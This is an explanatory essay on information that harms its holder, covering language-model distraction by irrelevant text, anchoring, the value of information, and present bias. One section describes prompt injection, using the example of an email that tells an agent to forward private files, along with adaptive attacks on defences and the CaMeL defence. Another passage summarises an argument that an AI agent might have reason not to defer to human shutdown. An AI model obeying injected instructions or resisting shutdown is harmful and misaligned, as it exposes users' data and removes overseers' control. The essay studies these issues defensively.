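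These figures combine all the alterations, so they do not show how much irrelevant text alone harms the newest models. Xu and colleagues separate the effects for five other models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For those five, irrelevant information did more damage than any other type of change on the professional tasks, but missing information did more damage on the software tasks. Each set contained only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

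More capable models' scores tended to fall less, but the relationship was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the professional tasks fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while that of the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. A model that scores well on clean tasks may therefore still do badly on cluttered ones.

### How attention spreads over irrelevant text

Language models like these combine information from different parts of their input through a calculation called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. When it predicts the next token, a component called an attention head gives every token so far a score for how well it matches what the head is looking for. The head then turns the scores into weights:

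weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. Raising it to any power gives a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. The head's output is a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. A model has many such heads, arranged in layers, and each computes its own scores.

An attention head of this kind therefore gives every token some weight, however small, and any weight that goes to a distractor leaves less for the other tokens. The head cannot ignore irrelevant text completely, as a person can by skipping a page after reading the heading.

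Suppose one relevant token scores 4 and every irrelevant token scores 0. Since e^4 is about 54.6 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token's weight among 10 irrelevant ones is 54.6 ÷ 64.6, or about 0.85. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it is 54.6 ÷ 1,054.6, or about 0.05. The relevant token still has the largest weight, but the irrelevant tokens together make up about 95 per cent of the average.

A model can avoid most of this dilution, even in a long document, by scoring relevant tokens far enough above irrelevant ones. If the relevant token scored 8.6 instead of 4, its weight would still be about 0.85 among 1,000 irrelevant tokens. This may be why some models coped with 128 irrelevant rules.

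A model has more trouble sharply separating relevant text from irrelevant text when the two are similar. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 irrelevant tokens are close to the topic and score 3. Because e^3 is about 20, each counts as much as 20 of the others, and the relevant token's weight falls from 0.052 to 0.018. If all 1,000 score 3, it falls to 0.003. The first 100 tokens to score 3 account for about two thirds of the total drop.

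Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derive this pattern in general form and find a similar one in models' accuracy. They filled a 128,000-token prompt with one passage that contained the answer and many that did not. The passages without the answer were either repetitions of a filler sentence or on-topic Wikipedia passages. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the share of on-topic passages from zero to 10 per cent caused 58 per cent of the total loss of accuracy, compared with the 10 per cent expected if each on-topic passage did equal harm.

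Dilution by the number of irrelevant tokens cannot fully explain distraction. Zhang and colleagues found that as few as 10 tokens of made-up words changed some answers, although 10 tokens take only 15 per cent of the weight in the example above.

### How a sentence about computers weakens "Berlin"

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced the effect of short irrelevant texts inside several models. In one example, they put different texts before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the raw score the model gave to the correct next word, "Berlin". Models turn such scores into probabilities with the same formula that produces attention weights.

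| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
| --- | --- |
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A fall of 2.3 in the score for "Berlin" makes the word about ten times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. In this example, a true sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as a false statement about the capital. The sentence about France helped, although it did not contain the answer either.

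The sentence about computers does not seem to disrupt what the model has stored about Germany, because measurements showed that the information the model associates with the subject of the question stayed almost unchanged. The word "Computers" may directly lower the score for "Berlin", but that does not seem to be the main cause of the distraction either.

The researchers searched for attention heads that gave weight to the irrelevant text and also gave less support to the right answer, which they call intrusion heads. They split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text raised the scores of words such as "Computers" but, on average, had almost no direct effect on the score of the right answer. The right answer lost support mainly because the words of the question contributed less.

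This fits the rule that attention weights add up to one, since weight that moves to "Computers" is no longer available for "capital" and "Germany". So the model can still have the relevant information but use it less.

To test whether these heads caused the errors, the researchers blocked about ten of them, roughly 1 per cent of a model's heads, from reading the added text, which shifted their attention weight to the remaining tokens. On four sets of tasks, including the maths problems of Shi and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, this recovered 57 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31 per cent, probably because the larger group included heads that the model also needs to read useful text.

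The experiments covered only small open base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or to reason at length. The four in the accuracy tests had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results do not show whether the same few heads matter in the much larger systems that companies sell. Even in the small models, these heads do not explain the remaining 43 per cent of the loss.

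Lee and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 reasoning model gave more attention to distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distractors causing errors, but it is only a correlation. A model that is already struggling with a question might also search more widely through the text.

### Instructions and repeated attempts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may ignore irrelevant information. This raised Codex's accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. Taking the most common of 20 answers gave 88.1 per cent accuracy but required 20 times as many attempts.

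Instructions have helped newer reasoning models less. Lee and colleagues found that prompts designed to help a model use long inputs rarely made it more resistant to distractors. When Rodionov and colleagues placed Shakespeare's text before the task, asking for maximum reasoning effort raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 67.0 to 70.9 per cent but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0 to 61.8 per cent.

### Filtering and clearing text

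Removing irrelevant text before the model reads it addresses the cause of the distraction, but the filter has to recognise what is irrelevant. Gao and colleagues found that filters helped mainly by making the prompt shorter, and that removing on-topic distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained. The earlier arithmetic explains this, because if a filter removes half of 1,000 on-topic tokens that score 3, the relevant token's weight rises only from 0.003 to 0.005.

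A filter strict enough to catch nearly all on-topic distractors will probably also remove some useful text. Text can be useful without containing the answer, as the sentence about France was. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives another example, in which a model had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its most likely continuations included "love" and "football", but "Spanish" became more likely when the prompt was preceded by a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian. A filter that kept only passages about Argentina would have removed that sentence.

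Language models can filter out irrelevant text themselves, but doing so exposes them to the same distractors. Lee and colleagues tried three methods in which a model revises its instructions or keeps organised notes. None made much difference. The methods often removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task required.

Another approach is to delete text that the model no longer needs. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that deletes old tool results as an agent approaches the limit of its context window. In the company's internal tests on complex search tasks, this improved performance by 29 per cent. Adding a tool that lets the agent save notes in files outside the context window raised the improvement to 39 per cent. In a test with 100 rounds of web search, clearing old results cut token use by 84 per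 cent.

Some of this improvement may come from freeing space in the context window rather than from reducing distraction. Anthropic notes that some of the long searches would otherwise have failed because the window was full. In a cleaner comparison, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Gemma 4 had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, either kept or removed the plays, and told the model to check everything again. Accuracy was 68.3 per cent with the plays and 71.8 per cent without them, so removing irrelevant text can help even after a model has done most of its reasoning.

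Removing text from an agent's context is risky because the agent often cannot predict what it will need later. An agent repairing a program might clear an old test log, then discover twenty steps later that the log held the only record of an error. Saving notes reduces this risk only if the notes include the right detail. If the source still exists, the agent can fetch it again, but only if it notices that something is missing.

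Xu and colleagues found that removing information from the user's request did far more damage on the software tasks than any other change, even though the agent could ask for what was missing. On the professional tasks, irrelevant information did more damage, so the same clearing policy could help with one kind of work and harm another.

### Training on noisy inputs

Training can teach a model to cope with distractors without removing them from the text. Yang and colleagues trained a very small model, with 1 billion parameters, on their maths problems. When trained on problems without distractors, it solved 32.4 per cent of problems that contained them. Training on problems with many distractors raised this to 59.5 per cent without lowering the score on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors was less successful, and accuracy on clean problems fell from 60.3 to 46.6 per cent.

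Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text also helped a larger model. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents lowered that model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 per cent before the training and by 10 per cent after it.

The training method affects how well a model handles irrelevant text. When Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate good answers to noisy questions, its average score with look-alike passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7, apparently because it lost some of its earlier abilities. Rewarding the model for correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and also rewarding it for picking out the useful information raised the score to 33.4. Unlike a filter, this approach leaves the text intact and requires the model to find the relevant material.

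Training can also restore the length of a model's reasoning without fully restoring its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model on examples with irrelevant text until its reasoning was almost as long with such text as without it. With 32,000 tokens of irrelevant conversation in the prompt, the model's accuracy was 89.8 per cent, compared with 96.1 per cent on problems without irrelevant text.

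Changing a model's internal calculations directly carries a risk similar to that of filtering. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the output of a broad group of attention heads with their output from before the irrelevant text was added. This reversed 41 to 90 per cent of the fall in the right answer's score. But when the added text stated the answer, the same change removed 45 to 87 per cent of its benefit. Blocking only ten heads from part of the prompt largely preserved the benefit of useful text, but someone still had to mark which part to block.

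## Information its holder cannot weigh correctly

An agent can find and understand relevant information and still do worse because of it, by giving it too much or too little weight. Psychologists have studied several such errors in people, and some have counterparts in language models. Philosophers have asked whether a rational agent that expects to misjudge a fact should refuse to learn it.

### Anchoring, temptation and suppressed thoughts

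In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce this effect, known as anchoring.

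*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people. In one, some participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and others read that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Both statements are true, but people who read the first gave much lower estimates of the distance. All four effects replicated and were larger than in the original research. Part of the shift may be reasonable, since someone with no idea of the distance might take the number as a hint.

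Arbitrary numbers seem to have less effect on what people will pay. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated a well-known study in which people considered an arbitrary price before saying what they would pay. They found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

How tempting a fact is can depend on how it is worded. A vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would not, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard. But when Taylor and Thompson reviewed the research in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), they found little evidence that vividness distorts judgement in general.

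The evidence on craving is stronger. In *Association of Drug Cues and Craving With Drug Use and Relapse*, Vafaie and Kober (2022) combined 237 studies and found that a one-unit rise in measures of craving or of responses to drug cues was associated with about twice the odds of later drug use or relapse. The finding is correlational, and most of the cues were not written descriptions, but it fits the earlier example of the recovering alcoholic whose preferences change after reading about a drink.

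People often fight temptation by trying to put the object out of mind, which can backfire. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked participants not to think of a white bear for five minutes, then let them think of it freely. In the second period, these participants thought of it more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020), a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found this rebound consistently. The unwanted thought became more frequent during suppression only when people were also doing a demanding mental task.

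### The same effects in language models

Language models also anchor. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that numerical hints shifted models' answers. Telling a model to reason step by step, ignore the hint or reflect on its answer was not enough to prevent this. Giving it hints from several angles worked better, presumably because no single number dominated. The models in that study are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

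An instruction not to mention something has the drawback of naming it. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on example conversations that avoided a forbidden topic. The trained model avoided such topics much better than a similar model that had only the instruction, and about as well as GPT-4.

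This resembles thought suppression only loosely. In people, the thought rebounds after they stop trying to suppress it, whereas a model's instruction, including the forbidden word, normally stays in its context window for the whole task. To show that the instruction itself does harm, an experiment would have to compare how often a model mentions the topic when the prompt contains the instruction and when the prompt doesn't refer to the topic. A developer can avoid the problem by telling the model what to write about instead, or by having a separate program check the output for the forbidden topic.

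### Why a rational agent might refuse to learn

Good's theorem does not apply to an agent that doubts it will update correctly. Neth points out that even an agent that always updates perfectly may have this doubt, and must then take into account the choices it would make if it updated wrongly.

Neth gives several reasons for such doubt. Whether someone will conditionalize tomorrow is a fact about the world, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have documented many departures from correct updating, and most people can remember some of their own. Certainty would also be impossible to correct, because an agent that gives zero probability to a failure and updates by conditionalization will still give it zero probability after learning that it has just taken a drug that impairs reasoning.

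A subjective Bayesian, who accepts any starting probabilities that obey the laws of probability, can reject these reasons. Neth replies that such a person has no grounds for requiring certainty either, because those laws do not imply that anyone will conditionalize.

The horse race described earlier shows how much doubt it takes to make refusal rational. A bettor who hears the weather forecast and backs the favoured horse gains 25 cents on average, while one who stays out gets nothing. Suppose that with probability e the bettor draws the wrong conclusion from the forecast and backs the other horse. That horse has only a ¼ chance of winning, so the bet is worth ¼ × $1 − ¾ × $2 = −$1.25. The value of hearing the forecast is then

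(1 − e) × 0.25 − e × 1.25 = 0.25 − 1.5e

The forecast is still worth 10 cents if e is 1/10, but it costs the bettor 5 cents on average if e is 1/5. The bettor should refuse to hear it if e exceeds 1/6.

Theforecast's value depends on the kind of mistake the bettor might make as well as its probability. If the only possible mistake were to ignore the forecast and stay out, the forecast would be worth 0.25 × (1 − e), which is never negative, so giving it too little weight in this example could waste it but not make it harmful.

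Giving information too much weight can harm its holder even when they draw the right conclusion from it. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. If the first toss is heads, she should give heads a ⅔ chance on the second. A small bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, is then worth 33 cents on average. A large bet, which wins $2 or loses $10, is worth −$2.

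If Ann overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent confident of heads, she will prefer the large bet. Neth uses exactly 90 per cent, but at that figure the two bets look equally good to her. If she would get nothing by choosing without seeing the first toss, she should refuse to see it when the chance of overreacting is more than 1/7.

Neth also proves that for any agent with some doubt about its updating, however small, there is a choice before which it should refuse free information. The proof constructs a bet that looks good only to an agent that has updated incorrectly. Suppose rain should make a bettor 75 per cent confident that horse A will win, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it will make them 80 per cent confident. Someone offers a bet, valid only if it rains, that pays $22 if A wins and loses $78 if it does not. The bet is worth taking only if the bettor is more than 78 per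 cent confident in A.

A bettor who updates correctly will decline the bet, but one who overshoots will take it and lose $3 on average. If no other bet is on offer and the chance of rain is ½, hearing the forecast costs the bettor who overshoots an average of 1.5 cents.

The result requires that the agent's mistakes not be systematically related to which act is best. Someone who departed from conditionalization because of clairvoyance would benefit from doing so. The result also shows only that such a choice exists, and the agent may never face it. Slight doubt about one's judgement is therefore a poor reason to avoid information in general. The case for refusing information is stronger when the likely mistake is large and its consequences are serious.

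Neth suggests that the risk of weighing information wrongly explains some ordinary behaviour. Investors avoid checking their portfolios every day because they might read too much into small changes. Teachers mark essays without seeing the names, so that a student's earlier grade doesn't count for more than it should. People avoid listening to a manipulator even when everything the manipulator says is true, because those truths were chosen for their effect. Neth admits that other explanations are possible, such as a dislike of bad news.

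### Correcting the updating or fixing the choice

A natural objection is that Ann should correct her reasoning and look at the coin. Neth agrees that people may be required to conditionalize, but notes that they still might not succeed. A runner can sincerely plan to finish a 10-kilometre race while recognising that they might drop out. Neth also proves that such doubt can never make information more valuable, which gives Ann a reason to become better at updating, but she has to decide now, with her current habits.

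Someone who overreacts to evidence could compensate by aiming to react less than she thinks she should, just as someone who is always half an hour late can plan to leave at 10 in order to leave by 10.30. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) discusses this idea, which comes from Miriam Schoenfield, and argues that conditionalization is a bad plan but a good disposition.

Horowitz's argument uses the example of a friend who is choosing a pet and likes other people to be right. You learn that the pet will be a salamander, either red or spotted. The friend will pick whichever kind you believe it will be, and will toss a coin if you are undecided.

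Being undecided seems the rational response. But a plan to become certain that the pet is red has better results when carried out, because it guarantees a true belief. Horowitz takes this as a sign that planning is the wrong model for updating, and that a person needs the disposition to conditionalize. That may be right, but an agent cannot acquire a disposition just by deciding to have it, so Ann's problem remains.

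A more practical reply is to commit to a choice in advance instead of trying to correct the updating. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye argues that free evidence is always worth having for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand, even if the agent is not certain that it will update correctly. In the horse race, the bettor could leave a binding order with the bookmaker to back A if the forecast is rain and B if it is sunshine. Hearing the forecast would then be worth 25 cents, however badly the bettor misjudged it afterwards.

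Ahmed and Salow reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They replace Good's advice with the principle that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Learning the answer is one way to do this, but a bettor can also leave a standing order that depends on the forecast, without hearing it. Ye objects that this principle is too weak, because a question with an obvious answer would satisfy it. For example, an agent that chooses immediately has trivially made its act depend on whether a two-headed coin will land heads.

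A binding order works for the horse race because the bettor knows every possible forecast and what to do about each. But a doctor who orders a broad set of tests cannot write down a response to every combination of results. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is rational to follow an earlier plan that one no longer thinks best. Ye takes no side and claims only that agents who follow their plans have no reason to avoid free evidence.

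An agent that cannot bind itself can still estimate whether its later judgement will be good enough. One warning sign is that every answer would shift its beliefs in the same direction. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines someone with a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When asked its colour, he says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre.

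Both answers are true, but a listener who simply rules out the missing colour will go from one-third to one-half confidence in teal, whatever the answer. Suppose a bet on teal wins 3 units or loses 2. Before the answer, the bet is worth −⅓ of a unit on average. Afterwards it will seem to be worth +½, so the listener would do better not to ask.

Pettigrew also sets out a condition called Total Trust, and Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that learning never looks harmful beforehand exactly when this condition holds. Roughly, Total Trust requires that if the agent supposes its later self will estimate a quantity at or above some level, its own estimate on that supposition is also at or above that level.

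The bettor with a one-in-five chance of error fails this test. A later self who backs horse A will think the bet worth taking. But if the bettor now supposes only that the later self will back A, then A's chance of winning is 0.8 × ¾ + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.65. That is below the two thirds needed to break even, so the bet is worth −5 cents, as before.

In the Off-Switch Game, a model proposed for keeping AI systems under human control, an AI agent always defers to people because it is uncertain what they want. This argument assumes that the agent values what it can learn from them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that did might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. An agent that doubted it would update its beliefs correctly could therefore have a reason not to defer.

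### Information that the holder obeys

Bostrom gives an example of someone who acts on a text when he could simply note what it says. Bob believes that a certain scripture contains only literal truths, and he is committed to following all its instructions. He does not know that one line is an instruction to drink sea water. If someone shows him the line, he will obey it and harm himself. The command is bad, but the information that harms him is true, because the scripture does contain that command.

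Bostrom classes this as an ideological hazard, in which information leads someone astray by interacting with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. It can happen even if Bob conditionalizes perfectly. He would expect to gain by reading more of the scripture, given what he believes about it, and this expectation is consistent with Good's theorem, in which the value of learning is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Only someone who knows that the scripture is unreliable can see the harm. Reading less in general would deprive Bob of any good advice the scripture contains, so a better remedy is to correct his belief about its authority.

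Bob's commitment can also be understood as a compulsion that operates whatever he believes. He then cannot learn something and carry on as before, an option that Good's proof requires. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for a cautious agent that works with a range of probabilities. Free information can have negative value for such an agent if it has to act on what it observes, but not if it may ignore it.

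AI agents face a similar hazard in prompt injection, where someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email tells it to forward private files to a stranger. The agent should report that the email contains this request. If it forwards the files instead, it has made Bob's mistake. As in Bob's case, the agent's information is true, since the email does contain the request.

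Language models are prone to mistaking information for instructions because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model has only learned to treat those parts differently, and its basic design doesn't enforce the distinction. Ordinary database software can accept a customer's text through a separate channel that never runs it as a command, whereas a language model processes an email and its instructions with the same calculations.

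Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, because a user may ask an agent to follow a recipe, install a program according to its manual, or do what a colleague asks in an email. The agent has to work out which instructions the user has authorised, and an attacker can write text that makes this difficult.

Measured success rates depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic reported in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

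Published defences have often looked stronger than they were. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against attempts to talk models out of their safety rules. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A low success rate for a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

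Other defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and some of these restrict what an agent can reach. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that would send it somewhere it should not go.

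In a standard test of AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security guarantees, while a system without the defence completed 84 per cent. Much like the bettor's standing order, CaMeL has the agent decide what to do before it reads anything that might mislead it. It also has the same limitation, because the agent cannot fully plan how to carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks" before reading the email. A malicious email can still corrupt a summary, even if it cannot change what the agent does next.

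## How knowledge weakens resolve in people

Learning a fact can harm a person even if they weigh it correctly, because their preferences may change before they act on it. Bostrom notes that a commitment hazard can arise for a single agent as well as between opponents. In the single-agent case, the opponent is the person's later self, and the information does harm by giving that self a reason to abandon the plan.

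Such plans are fragile because of present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times. Economists often model it by multiplying all future benefits and costs by a number β between 0 and 1, while leaving present ones unchanged. As *Information Nudges and Self-Control* explains, someone with this bias may want to cheat on a diet today and keep to it from tomorrow. The next day they want the same thing again, so the diet never starts.

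### Choosing not to know

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, modelled a person with present bias who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may do harm later, and who can learn about the harm for free. They showed that someone who cannot bind their later selves may stop learning before they know everything, and may be better off for it.

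Suppose consuming gives 3 units of immediate pleasure and causes 10 units of harm later with probability q. The later self makes the choice and counts future harm at half, so it compares 3 with 5q and consumes if q is below 0.6. The earlier self discounts the pleasure and the harm equally because both lie in the future. It compares 3 with 10q and approves only if q is below 0.3.

Suppose q is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average is 0.65, so a later self who doesn't know q abstains, and the payoff is 0. A later self who knows q abstains at 0.9 but consumes at 0.4, which the earlier self values at 3 − 4 = −1. Before q is known, the earlier self therefore values the free information at ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5.

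Good's proof relies on an informed agent still being able to choose the act that looked best before. The person in the example can still abstain, but their earlier self no longer makes the choice. Galanis (2021) proves that, for a broad class of preferences, information always has positive value exactly when an agent who prefers an act after learning something would also have preferred, beforehand, to choose it in that event. His result concerns attitudes to uncertainty, but the person in the example violates the same condition at q = 0.4.

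The information does harm only for some starting beliefs. If q had a 70 per cent chance of being 0.4, its average would be 0.55, and an ignorant later self would consume whatever the true value. The earlier self would value that at 3 − 5.5 = −2.5. An informed later self would consume only if q were 0.4, which raises the expected value for the earlier self to 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, so the earlier self should want the information.

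A more serious difficulty is that the later self wants to look. It values consuming at 3 − 2 = 1 when q is 0.4, which has a one-in-two chance, so looking is worth 0.5 on average. Concern for the selves who come after it can stop it from looking. Suppose the same choice comes up every day, with the same unknown q. Looking gains today's self 0.5 on average, but if q is 0.4, every later self will consume as well. Today's self counts each of those lapses at half of −1, so given the one-in-two chance, each future day lowers the expected value of looking by 0.25. With more than two such days ahead, it does better not to look.

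This reasoning breaks down if the temptation has a known last day. The self on that day has no later self to protect and will look, so the self on the day before gains nothing by staying ignorant, and so on back to the first day. Without a last day, ignorance can be a stable habit, but so can full learning, because someone who expects to look tomorrow has no reason to hold back today. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model all of the person's successive selves prefer the habit of ignorance.

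### Confidence and the will to work

With work, the effort comes first and the reward later. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, use this timing to explain why people protect a good opinion of their own abilities. They assume that people update their beliefs correctly but do not know how able they are.

With the same numbers as before, suppose a project costs 3 units of effort now and pays 10 later if it succeeds. The later self, who has to do the work, counts the reward at half and works only if the chance of success is above 0.6. The earlier self wants the work done if the chance is above 0.3. News that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.6 ends an effort that the earlier self thought worth making. News that it is below 0.3 prevents a waste of effort. If the person would have worked without the news, then

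value of learning = average loss avoided below 0.3 − average gain forgone between 0.3 and 0.6

People's average confidence isn't enough to tell whether the truth will hurt them. Two writers might each put their chance of finishing a good novel at 0.7 on average. The first thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. An honest expert opinion would leave her 1 unit worse off on average, because she would give up if the chance were 0.5, even though the novel would still be worth 5 − 3 = 2. The second thinks the chance is 0.9 with probability ¾ and 0.1 with probability ¼. The same opinion would leave him ½ a unit better off on average, because he would abandon the novel if the chance were only 0.1.

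People who would give up anyway can only gain from learning more, since bad news changes nothing and good news might get them started. Bénabou and Tirole also prove that if one person prefers ignorance to stay motivated, so does anyone more confident, because the more confident person has more to lose. "More confident" has a precise definition here, which compares the two people's whole range of beliefs. But someone sure that their chance of success is above 0.6 will work whatever they learn, so the information can neither help nor hurt them.

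Good news can also reduce effort. On a pass-or-fail exam, a student who learns that she is very able may decide she can pass without studying. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why some people play down their past successes.

Forgetting bad news is a less reliable protection than never hearing it. In the same model, people can make themselves less likely to remember a failure, for example by avoiding reminders of it. But they know they do this, so when they recall only successes, they wonder whether they have forgotten failures. As a result, even someone who has had only good news is less encouraged by it.

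The first writer gives up because she is uncertain, not because she was biased, whereas Bostrom's de-biasing hazard concerns people who overrate themselves and benefit from it. If a writer believes her chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, her mistake keeps her working, which is worth 2 units to her earlier self, and correcting it loses those 2 units. If her real chance is 0.2, the mistake leaves her earlier self 1 unit worse off, and correcting it prevents that loss.

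In Bostrom's example of the entrepreneur, a founder who learns the odds of success and takes a safe job may be better off, while the loss may fall on other people. The odds are then an information hazard, but not one that harms the person who knows them.

### What the experiments show

In *More effort with less pay*, Huck, Szech and Wenner (2025) tested whether knowing that a reward is low discourages people. Participants in Berlin had an hour to type strings of 60 characters backwards, but could read a magazine instead. In the main groups, participants earned either €1 or 10 cents per correct string, with equal probability. Some learned their rate before starting and others only afterwards. Another group worked for a known rate of 55 cents, the average of the two, and a later group for a known rate of 80 cents.

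| What participants knew about their pay | Average correct strings |
| --- | --- |
| It was 10 cents | 20.7 |
| It was 55 cents | 24.7 |
| It was 80 cents | 27.9 |
| It was €1 | 26.2 |
| It was 10 cents or €1, but not which | 28.0 |

The two groups who learned their rate completed 23.4 strings on average, fewer than those who worked without knowing it. Another 95 participants could choose whether to learn their rate, and 30 declined. Those 30 averaged 30 correct strings, but they had chosen not to know, so the comparison between the assigned groups is better evidence that the information itself lowered performance.

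Huck and colleagues conclude that participants who didn't know their rate probably assumed it would be high, so telling them removed a useful illusion, much as in a de-biasing hazard. Carrillo and Mariotti's model probably doesn't explain the result. People who reason correctly about an unknown rate should work about as hard as they would for a guaranteed 55 cents, or less hard if they dislike risk, but these participants did more. Some may also have worked better without the pressure of a known high rate. Of the 30 who declined to learn their rate, 8 mentioned stress or pressure and 7 wanted to stay motivated.

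It is also unclear that the information harmed the participants, though their ignorance clearly benefited the employer. At 10 cents a string, seven more strings were worth 70 cents, and someone who would rather have read the magazine may have been glad to know the rate. Of the 65 participants who chose to learn their rate, 49 said they wanted to adjust their effort to it.

People sometimes damage their own chances of success to avoid learning how able they are. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) describes an experiment by Berglas and Jones in which participants answered either solvable or unsolvable questions and then heard that they had done well. Before a second test, they chose between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it. Those who had faced unsolvable questions, and so had reason to think their success was a fluke, chose the impairing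 drug more often.

This fits the motivation model, since failing under the drug would be weak evidence about their ability. But people also handicap themselves more when others are watching, which suggests that some want an excuse to give other people.

Another experiment in the same review fits the model less well. Eil and Rao gave people hints about their intelligence or attractiveness and then offered the full results. Those whose hints were worse than expected were less likely to want the results, and some paid to avoid them. If motivation were all that mattered, people with low confidence would be eager for feedback. A wish to avoid painful news explains their behaviour better.

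Accurate information can also strengthen resolve. *Information Nudges and Self-Control* cites studies suggesting that warnings about drinking have a significant effect on pregnant women. Confidence can also do harm. Bénabou and Tirole quote a review of psychological research which found that people with high self-esteem persist longer after a failure, but also keep working at problems that have no solution. Such people would benefit from learning that a problem can't be solved.

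Many people refuse information for reasons other than protecting a plan. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports that 58 per cent of participants in an experiment with restaurant-style meals ignored free information about calories, and that those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Its explanation is that not knowing let them enjoy the food without guilt. Their ignorance served the present self at the expense of the later one, the reverse of what happens in Carrillo and Mariotti's model.

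Ignorance may also result from present bias and benefit no one. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) shows that people with present bias can keep putting off learning how weak their self-control is, even when learning takes only a little time.

### When a warning or a commitment works better

Ignorance is a crude protection because it hides the facts that would support the plan along with those that would undermine it. Suppose q in the consumption example could be 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances. At 0.1, even the earlier self approves of consuming, which is then worth 3 − 1 = 2. An ignorant later self relies on the average q, about 0.47, and always consumes, which the earlier self values at −1.67. With full information, the later self consumes only at 0.1 and 0.4, which the earlier self values at 0.33 on average.

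A vaguer message works better than either. Suppose a doctor who knows q says only whether it is above 0.3. A patient who gets the warning knows that q is 0.4 or 0.9, estimates it at 0.65 on average, and abstains. A patient who gets no warning consumes, as both selves want. The earlier self's average rises to 0.67, the highest possible. In a model based on Carrillo and Mariotti's, *Information Nudges and Self-Control* proves that a warning covering every risk above some cutoff is always at least as good as any other way of releasing the information.

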